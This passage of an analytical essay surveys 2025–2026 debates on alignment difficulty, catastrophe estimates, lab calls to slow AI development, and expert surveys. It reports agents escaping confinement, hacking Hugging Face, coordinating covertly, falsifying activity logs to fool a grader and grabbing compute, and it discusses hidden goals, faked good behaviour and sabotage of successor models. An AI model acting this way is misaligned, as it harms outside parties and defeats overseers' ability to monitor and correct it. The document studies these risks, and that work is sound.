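Leike writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people can read what a model did, understand it and decide whether it was acceptable. Every success described above depended on this, including the automated audit, where people checked the auditor's work. Once a model does things that people cannot follow, he expects alignment work to feel like improving a test score without seeing the test or fully trusting it.

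Hubinger makes the same point about ground truth, a reliable answer to whether a given action was good or bad. He says nobody has really had to supervise a system smarter than themselves yet. Current models can produce transcripts so long that people need help reading them, but people can still understand everything in them.

Hubinger also hasn't seen the hard version of the hidden-motives problem. Today's misaligned models usually write down their bad reasoning where people can read it, and their misbehaviour tends to be melodramatic. He suspects that models learn behaviour like blackmail from stories about evil AIs. A more capable model might instead act on its own guess about how a real superintelligence would behave, and would hide its motives better. Garriga-Alonso replied that no training text comes from a real superintelligence, so such an imitation would probably be incoherent. Hubinger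 thinks heavy enough training could still produce it.

At the start of 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible sources of hidden misalignment. He reviewed them in late 2025.

| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe (early 2024) | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a bad character learned from text | 10–15% | No new figure; only easy cases so far |
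| Rewarding results on long real-world tasks creates an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | No new figure; still the most worrying, hardly encountered |

He did not combine these figures. If the three are independent and the two older estimates still stand, the total has gone from

1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 32% to 1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) ≈ 43%

down to between 29 and 39%. Two years of good news about current models would then have lowered his estimate by about three percentage points, because most of the risk he sees comes from training that companies have barely begun. Running a business for years, for example, rewards an AI for gathering money and influence and for staying in operation. An agent with long-term goals would also have a reason to fake good behaviour so that nobody changed those goals.

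Anthropic's alignment researchers hope to hand the problem over to AI before it gets that hard. Leike argues that people need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He was already hopeful about this at OpenAI, when he told 80,000 Hours that judging such research is easier than producing it. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. It could also pass the team's interview on coming up with research ideas.

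The weak point is work without a clear right answer, such as deciding which research is worth doing. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on supervising models at difficult tasks of this kind, and Leike says it made little progress. He thinks researchers could work around this by letting models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. One reader objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would share blind spots. Repeating an experiment would not expose an error that every copy makes. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on huge numbers of AIs doing research, including Plan A.

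Garriga-Alonso thinks each model can help to align the next, which will be only slightly smarter. Hubinger calls this the main hope but fears that a misaligned model would sabotage the work and align its successor to itself. It would not need to be able to take over the world, because it could leave that to a later model. To take invented numbers, suppose that each handover has a 97% chance of preserving good values and that nobody can repair a failure afterwards. The chance of getting through ten handovers is

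0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

Hubinger also argued that the gap between successive models is growing. A researcher who had worked on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index disputed this because the index has risen roughly in a straight line. By that measure, the handovers need not get harder, but nobody knows how well the index tracks the difficulty of supervising a model.

People outside Anthropic have reached similar conclusions. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, spoke to Reed (2026) at the end of June. He thought that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, and a "phase shift" as models moved beyond human intelligence.

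### The agents of summer 2026

Garriga-Alonso, Dalrymple, Leike and Hubinger published these assessments before OpenAI's agents broke out of their confinement in May 2026 and hacked other companies in July. So the assessments cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind, but the incidents are relevant to some of the claims in them.

The agents' behavior counts most against Garriga-Alonso's essay. He wrote that as companies add reinforcement learning, models "just get better at following developer intent", but these agents worked together to cheat on their tasks. His reading of the stock-trading experiment also suggests that a model behaves well once it knows what its developers want, whereas these agents acted against their instructions. He could fairly answer that none of them was trying to take over the world, and that he had predicted occasional failures from which developers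 would learn.

Leike had ranked GPT-5.2 equal to Anthropic's best model on the automated audit. A few months later, OpenAI's agents did things that such an audit is meant to prevent. Those agents may not have been running on GPT-5.2, so the audit may have been accurate for the model it tested. But a good score in late 2025 was evidently a poor predictor of how OpenAI's agents would behave by the following summer.

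The incidents fit Hubinger's forecast better, because he expected behaviour to worsen as companies trained models on longer tasks. Some of the agents obtained extra computing resources, the kind of behaviour he thought such training would encourage. The incidents do not confirm his main fear, an AI that keeps a hidden goal for a long time, because an agent can take computing power just to finish its current task.

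### What the optimists want from governments

Dalrymple's policy views changed the most. In 2023 he strongly favoured international governance and spoke for it at the first AI Safety Summit. He now sees little hope in it. He told Vals that governments have lost interest and that nobody can stop dangerous AI from spreading, because of freely downloadable models and China's progress in chipmaking. He thinks the world should have paused AI development in 2023, but that pausing now would be exceptionally dangerous because attackers would keep the models they already have, while defenders would not get the better ones they need, for instance to rewrite critical software so that it is provably secure. He told Alfour that "the only way out is through," and he would rather let AI systems improve themselves faster.

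The argument about spreading models is a political judgement that a pessimist about alignment could share. Dalrymple's call to go faster, however, depends on his technical optimism. He says the benefits of acceleration outweigh the downsides now but did not a year earlier, when he thought AI was much more likely to cause extinction.

He calls a risk of 5 to 8% unacceptable. In the same month that he announced this estimate, he warned in a Guardian interview that the world might not have time to prepare for AI's dangers (Milmo (2026), in *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*). According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), his programme had already stopped investing in specialised AI systems because AI was advancing faster than expected, and had shifted its effort to tools that any advanced AI could use.

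His figure is also hard to compare with other people's because he thinks it would be a mistake for recognisably human institutions to keep control of the long-term future. He might count a world in which AIs had taken charge and treated people well as a success, whereas Christiano's 22% estimate for an AI takeover includes cases in which most people survive.

Garriga-Alonso's confidence mainly changed what he thinks people should work on. His list includes factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and preventing anyone from becoming a permanent dictator. He takes no position in the essay on a pause. He told Hubinger that the world would be in terrible shape if everyone stopped doing alignment research, but that current spending seemed enough. He has not left the subject entirely. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes him in its profile *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*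 as an independent researcher working on "self-alignment".

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the optimistic case earlier, in a 2023 essay called *AI is easy to control*. They argued that developers have far more power over a neural network than anyone has over a human brain, because they can read and change every number in it and run as many experiments as they like. Pope had already written a long reply to Yudkowsky, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Belrose argued separately that a pause would backfire because alignment researchers would lose access to better models to experiment on, development would move to less careful countries, and the overhang of unused chips would grow. The argument about access is strong only if experiments on today's models carry over to much smarter ones, and Leike and Hubinger say nobody knows whether they do. The other two arguments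 should worry pessimists as well. The essays also predate the use of reinforcement learning on anything like the present scale, so they are weak evidence about the models it has since produced.

People who think alignment is possible can also support strict rules. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, said in December 2025 that he thought people could build safe AI, but that companies would not do so without regulation. According to Transformer, he said companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that society accepts from technologies such as nuclear reactors. If the present risk were 10%, a millionfold improvement would reduce it to one in ten million. By that standard, even Dalrymple's 5% is far too high, so a regulator who accepted his estimate would still have good reason to refuse a licence.

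*How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) attributes a falling P(doom) to the nature of language models and progress in aligning them, but still favors having more time. It guesses that the field has done 10 to 20% of the necessary work. Finishing would therefore take five to ten times the total work done so far, or 2.3 to 3.3 doublings. If the total doubled every three years, an illustrative rate, this would take another 7 to 10 years. The essay considers this kind of progress too slow given when it expects superintelligence. It recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining extra time.

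Leike and Hubinger are in a similar position, though neither proposes a slowdown in his post. Leike writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that there may be little time left to work out how to align a superintelligence. Hubinger worries that racing companies will reach the hard problems without enough time to solve them, even with AI's help. He wants to use model organisms to show that those problems are real, because he thinks the rest of the world will need that evidence before it invests heavily in solving them.

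## Calls from inside the laboratories to slow development in 2026

In July 2026, Leike signed a letter asking the United States government to help prepare for a slowdown, though he had not proposed one in January. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. These people build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and most of them do not think alignment is hopeless. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and the naive expectation is that someone this confident would see little need for delay.

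### A weaker pledge in February

At the start of the year, Anthropic was becoming less willing to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have before it develops more capable models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company revised the policy in February, dropping its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

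A company that pauses without a lead mainly delays itself, so Anthropic could have made this change without becoming any more confident about alignment. Amodei's views at the time suggest the same. He already expected rapid change, and in a passage that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he also warned against "doomerism" and complained that some people had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Before 2023, MIRI had held back from campaigning for a halt for a similar reason.

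### The employees' letter

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) when it appeared on 28 July. The number later reached 1,386. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and several of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company, citing its own research on recursive self-improvement as a reason (statement quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

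The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request for these means resembles MIRI's "off switch".

The letter has no date for AGI and no estimate of how hard alignment is. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They accepted that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but saw a real risk that AI would improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. People could agree with all of this whether they think alignment needs two more years or two generations. This helps explain why so many people signed, and it makes the letter poor evidence that they are pessimistic about alignment.

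Their personal comments differ more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky does, and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, thought the leading companies were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that measures to slow development would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

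Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories turned to the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and AI may arrive almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

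The summer's incidents made the request seem more urgent. In a July test, OpenAI's agents communicated through a software repository shared by their separate environments, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to look for answers, and altered records of their own activity to deceive the automated grader. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew far more alarmed in August as they learned how long OpenAI had failed to notice the agents' message board.

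### Amodei changes his mind

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

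He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, with nearly the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Antitrust law may forbid such agreements between competitors, so he asked for government help. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the last part of his plan, which has four levels of possible cooperation with China, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause.

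Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Pachocki also issued a warning in September. He and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then published a joint paper with others including deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the Chinese response called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but by the end of November there were no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. By then, eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's essay, which was between a fifth and two fifths of the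 time he had estimated it might take for agents to be able to seize the internet.

### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives most of the details. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier company would also have to admit outside evaluators.

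Amodei's main rule against a sudden takeoff would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. The company could still use the model for safety research during that time, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy a model above a threshold until their safeguards had improved to match. Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no values for them, so nobody can yet tell how much they would slow development.

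Anthropic also took some steps by itself, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes. It postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. It also began moving more than 100 people into alignment and security, and adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarises a note in which Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the six weeks lost.

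A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman had argued in 2023 that a slow takeoff was safer, and such limits would be one way to get it. They also wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding, so someone who expected alignment to succeed could still support the limits.

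Some employees wanted to go further than their employers did. According to Ya Libnan, Axios had reported shortly before that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones altogether.

### A low risk now and a high risk later

Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at 25%. "Very badly" is broader than extinction or an AI takeover and could include misuse, so his figure is not directly comparable with Christiano's or Yudkowsky's. His figure is still very high for someone whose company, Anthropic, rated the misalignment risk of its new model "low" in September. The rating appeared in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests.

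The system card's rating applies to one model, as its developer intends to use it, while Amodei's 25% has to cover every model that companies build from now on, including much more capable ones that people do not yet know how to supervise.

To use invented numbers, suppose that today's model has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the risk doubles with each generation because abilities grow faster than safeguards. The seventh model would then have a 12.8% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe over seven generations would be

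1 − (0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984 × 0.968 × 0.936 × 0.872) ≈ 23%.

If a slower pace gave safety research more time between models, so that the risk grew by only half each time, today's risk would still be 0.2%, but the total over seven generations would fall to about 6%. A lab could reasonably release today's model and still want to slow down, since most of the danger comes from the last few models.

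Amodei reasons the same way about the Hugging Face attack. He thinks agents no more misaligned than OpenAI's could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. On this view, if the risk is low today, that may be only because the models are still too weak to do much damage.

The argument assumes that Anthropic can tell when the risk stops being low. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can do so, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz wants a proper safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe enough to build. The gap is serious because Anthropic's own researchers expect their tests to become harder to trust as models improve. If a misaligned model can pass those tests, a company that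 waits for a bad result before stopping may stop too late.

Amodei also faces a tension in continuing to build something he thinks has a 25% chance of ending very badly. He answers that the risk depends on what developers do, and that a careful leading company can get others to copy its practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

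### What a year or two would achieve

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. He believes a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He writes that today's models are an almost endless "gold mine" of insight.

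MIRI could use the same comparison against him. If the models of 2023 were like bacteria compared with those of 2026, the models of 2026 may be like bacteria compared with a superintelligence, and studying them may not reveal the main problems.

| | Amodei's paced development | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How soon each model can improve the next, and capabilities that outgrow their safeguards | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence |
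| Time it is meant to gain | A year or two | Possibly decades |
| Main use of the time | Studying and correcting current models | Developing a mature science of alignment; for Yudkowsky and Soares, enhancing human intelligence |
| Role of China | Desirable, but American companies can start without it | Essential |

Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in three years. A two-year delay would be just enough if alignment research needs five years, but would leave researchers 25 years short if it needs 30. Amodei claims only that two more years would lower the risk, so he doesn't have to believe they would finish the work. He does have to believe that researchers can study most of the remaining problems in present or slightly better models. Leike and Hubinger, who work for him, are less sure of this.

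Amodei's plan has one advantage over a simple delay. During each waiting period, the newest model could work on safety but not on capabilities, so alignment research would get the best available help first. If AI can speed up this research as much as Kokotajlo and Greenblatt hope, three months could produce as much progress as years of human work. The advantage disappears if the new model is misaligned and sabotages the research.

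Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, thinks the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first read Amodei as offering to slow down to 50, but after seeing the 14-day waiting period he changed this to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Under the law Amodei proposes, they would come to

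6 × 60 = 360 days to 6 × 90 = 540 days,

or roughly 12 to 18 months. Häggström's criticism is therefore fair to what Anthropic has promised, but the proposed law could provide most of the year or two that Amodei wants. The actual delay would probably be shorter unless the agency extended the waits, because people and older models could keep working on capabilities in the meantime.

Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. But his bacteria argument no longer counts against a halt, because MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep existing models, which researchers could go on studying. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. His answer would show how much of his opposition to a halt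 depends on China and how much on his confidence in alignment.

### Whose interests a slower pace would serve

Many critics think the companies are asking for rules that would protect them from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small custom models cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar case. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when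 Amodei published his first essay. By the time of the second, it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market.

The objection about small companies is weaker against the November plan, which exempts them. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, so the exemption would miss some of the danger. Extending the plan to cover those models would burden new companies.

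Sacks also argues that the leading companies need no permission to slow down, and that legal liability already gives them a reason to prevent misalignment. Anthropic's six-week delay supports the first claim, but only for a small slowdown. The second claim is less convincing. OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, so its customers had little reason to punish it by leaving. Courts can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

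The choice of evaluators is harder to defend. Bank examiners work for the regulator, as The New Indian Express notes, whereas the companies would invite and contract the evaluators Amodei describes. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister. Mowshowitz adds that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Much of this objection would not apply if a public agency chose and paid the evaluators.

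The companies' interests don't settle whether a slowdown would make AI safer. A company can profit from a rule that is also good for the public, and more than a thousand employees of competing companies had asked for the means to slow down before Amodei wrote his essay. But those interests are a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the details of any such rule.

### Rivals who may not slow down

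ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* addresses the usual objection to an American slowdown, that China would take the lead. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. These companies train on the outputs of American models, for example, and use methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk puts them about six to seven months behind but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely.

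This reply is fairly strong when the delay is a few months. Over two years, Chinese companies would have more time to develop their own methods. The reply has little bearing on a halt that lasts for decades.

An agreement with China would be safer, but compliance with a speed limit is hard to verify. Amodei's model is SALT, the arms-limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which capped missiles that satellites could count. The New Indian Express objects that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A halt would be easier to verify in this respect, because inspectors would only need to know whether a large training run was under way. To enforce a waiting period, they would also need to know which model had contributed to the research. Evaluators inside a company could probably find this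 out, but Chinese companies would have to admit them too.

The same column describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players. In one version, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat, so reliable inspection could be enough to get both to pause. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The column argues that Amodei assumes the second version and relies on export controls to keep China behind. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips does not make it stop. If that is right, telling Beijing what the agents did at Hugging Face could do more for a joint slowdown than another chip restriction.

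## What surveys of the field show

The people in the seven cases are unusual in having published their reasons at length. To show how common their combinations of views are, a survey would have to ask a representative sample of alignment researchers how hard alignment is, when superintelligence will arrive, how fast takeoff will be and what governments should do. It would also have to report which answers go together. None of the surveys below does all of this, and they cover takeoff speed least.

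### Doubts about alignment and support for slowing down

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, ran a survey in early 2024. About 125 people took part, almost all of them recruited through the company's LessWrong post *survey for alignment researchers*, which promised anonymity. AE Studio gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) published the results that May in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.

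Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Most did not think alignment research was on track to solve alignment. More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development"; Berg and colleagues put the figure at roughly two thirds. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did.

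These majorities need not consist of the same people. But if more than 60% supported a pause or slowdown and more than half did not expect AGI within five years, the share who held both views must have been more than

60% + 50% − 100% = 10%.

If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 30%. At least a dozen respondents wanted AI to slow down without expecting AGI by early 2029. This is some evidence that people can want a delay without having very short timelines, though this group would include anyone who expected AGI in 2031.

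Berg and colleagues do not report how these answers correlate, but the anonymised data are public in the project's code repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, so other researchers could calculate this. They did find that personality and moral values predict people's views better than chance. The best predictor of respondents' positions on a pause was how much they valued individual liberty. People who agree about alignment may therefore disagree about a pause for political reasons. But the test left out respondents' technical beliefs, so it cannot show whether those matter more than personality and moral values.

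The statement about pausing also covers policies as different as MIRI's halt and Amodei's slower pace. A small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025, *polls on de accelerating ai*, separated some of the options. Of 39 voters, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately and 21% wanted one only after a particular event or threshold. Together these groups make up 60% of voters, but only the first two, 39%, wanted to stop immediately. The voters were forum users rather than a sample of alignment researchers, and each vote changed a result by about 2.5 percentage points.

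Someone can think alignment research is not on track to solve the problem before AGI and still expect significant progress by then. AE Studio's respondents were more optimistic about such progress than they expected their colleagues to be. Berg and colleagues summarise the "on track" result as a judgement about solving alignment before AGI, but the survey statement, as they quote it, doesn't mention a deadline.

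Some readers doubted that the sample represented established researchers. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for at least two years. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, received 37 of the 93 donations. One respondent had heard of the survey through the camp's chat group while the camp's funding was in doubt. AE Studio replied that only seven respondents said they were involved with the camp, that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research had taken part.

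Support for a pause or slowdown seems to vary with experience. One reader filtered the data and found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper were in favour, compared with about 75% of those who had not. Both groups had a majority in favour, but the size of the overall majority depends on what share of respondents had published.

### How closely timelines track risk

A more senior group answered a survey in February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security. The summit is a small, invitation-only event for leaders and prominent thinkers on risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and for the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AGI. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and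 more cheaply than people. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers.

| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

Most respondents gave dates within a few years of one another, but their risk estimates ranged from almost negligible to almost certain. Nine people put the risk at 70% or more.

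The correlation between the year and the risk was −0.25. A correlation of −1 would mean that later dates went with lower risk in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship at all. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the two answers have in common:

(−0.25)² ≈ 6%.

The standard deviation of the risk estimates, a measure of their spread, was 24.2 percentage points. Someone who used respondents' dates to predict their risk estimates would still be left with a spread of

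24.2 × √(1 − 0.0625) ≈ 23.4 points.

Knowing when a respondent expected AGI was therefore almost no help in guessing how worried he or she was.

With only 59 people, the correlation is also uncertain. The usual method converts it to a scale on which sampling error is roughly the same size for any correlation, adds a margin on each side and converts back. If *r* is the correlation and *n* the number of people, the 95% interval on the new scale is

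½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)] ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3) = −0.255 ± 0.262.

Converted back, this range is about −0.48 to 0.01. The results are compatible with a moderate tendency for people with short timelines to be more worried, and barely compatible with no tendency. It would be surprising if the relationship were as strong as naively expected, at least among people like those surveyed.

The link between timelines and other views might be stronger in a group with more varied timelines, because larger differences would have more chance to affect those views. Nobody in the survey gave a date after 2045, whereas Benson-Tilsen's median in 2023 was about 2075. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether people who expect AGI in 50 years are relaxed about it.

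Respondents also interpreted the questions differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of the present-day kind remained. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely and not necessarily bad. Some gave later dates for AGI because the definition included physical jobs, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier if it had covered only computer work. These differences add noise, which tends to hide a real relationship.

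Most importantly for this question, the risk estimate does not measure technical pessimism, because it combines a judgement about alignment with judgements about companies and governments, and it can include disasters unrelated to misalignment. Two people who both estimate a 25% risk might disagree completely about how hard alignment is.

### What the summit's attendees wanted more of

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, a slight preference for less effort. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

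The people who expected AGI later were less eager for work on misalignment, as one might naively expect. But many of them expected it only a few years after 2032, and it would be odd if those few years made misalignment a minor problem. They may have thought that other dangers were more neglected. The most popular choice was people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Dai had a similar worry about MIRI's campaign, that a successfully aligned AI could still serve bad ends.

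The scale is also hard to interpret. One commenter guessed that some respondents assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem meant less for another, while others asked for more of everything. A slightly negative average could come from mixing the two kinds of answers.

Respondents could choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people. The answers don't show why so few chose it. Some respondents may have lost hope that research will finish in time, as MIRI did before it turned to politics, while others may think technical research is going well or already has enough money.

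There is some evidence that the attendees had similar priorities despite different views of alignment. In memos they wrote for the summit, some thought alignment might be solvable and that developers had greatly reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought those models were already misaligned in a way that would threaten humanity's survival if they were more capable. They also disagreed about whether having AI do alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope. The published results do not link individual memos to survey answers, so they don't show whether the optimists and the pessimists wanted the same policies. The list of problems also left out a pause, which one respondent wanted to add and give the highest score.

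### Beliefs about AI and preferences about building it

A broader survey of AI experts comes closer to connecting technical beliefs with policy. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% (111 people) answered. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge in which Field took part.

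Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who agreed with one of these three statements tended to agree with the other two: that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. Participants with this outlook, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", usually wanted AGI sooner. Participants who agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to agree that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field calls this second outlook "AI as uncontrollable agent".

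Views on policy are most clearly connected to views on whether AIs can be turned off. People who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave an average rating of 1.8 to the statement that badly behaved AIs can always be turned off, while those who wanted to build it soon gave it 3.4. This difference is in the direction one would naively expect.

Field's results, however, are stronger evidence that these beliefs are connected than that experts fall into two camps. The same answers would also be correlated if experts were spread along a single scale from relaxed to very worried.

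Safety researchers differed from the rest on several statements that matter here.

| Statement (average score, 1–5) | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off misbehaving AIs | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

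On average, the safety researchers were the most worried and the most inclined to think that present methods can lead to AGI. Kokotajlo's combination of views would be closer to theirs than Byrnes's or Benson-Tilsen's would, as Byrnes would expect. But every average in the safety column is a multiple of one seventh, so the column probably represents only seven people. A group this small, mostly from one programme, cannot show what alignment researchers believe.

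Field also asked how familiar people were with the AI safety literature. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same useful things, such as their own survival, well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, or about 5% of the variation.

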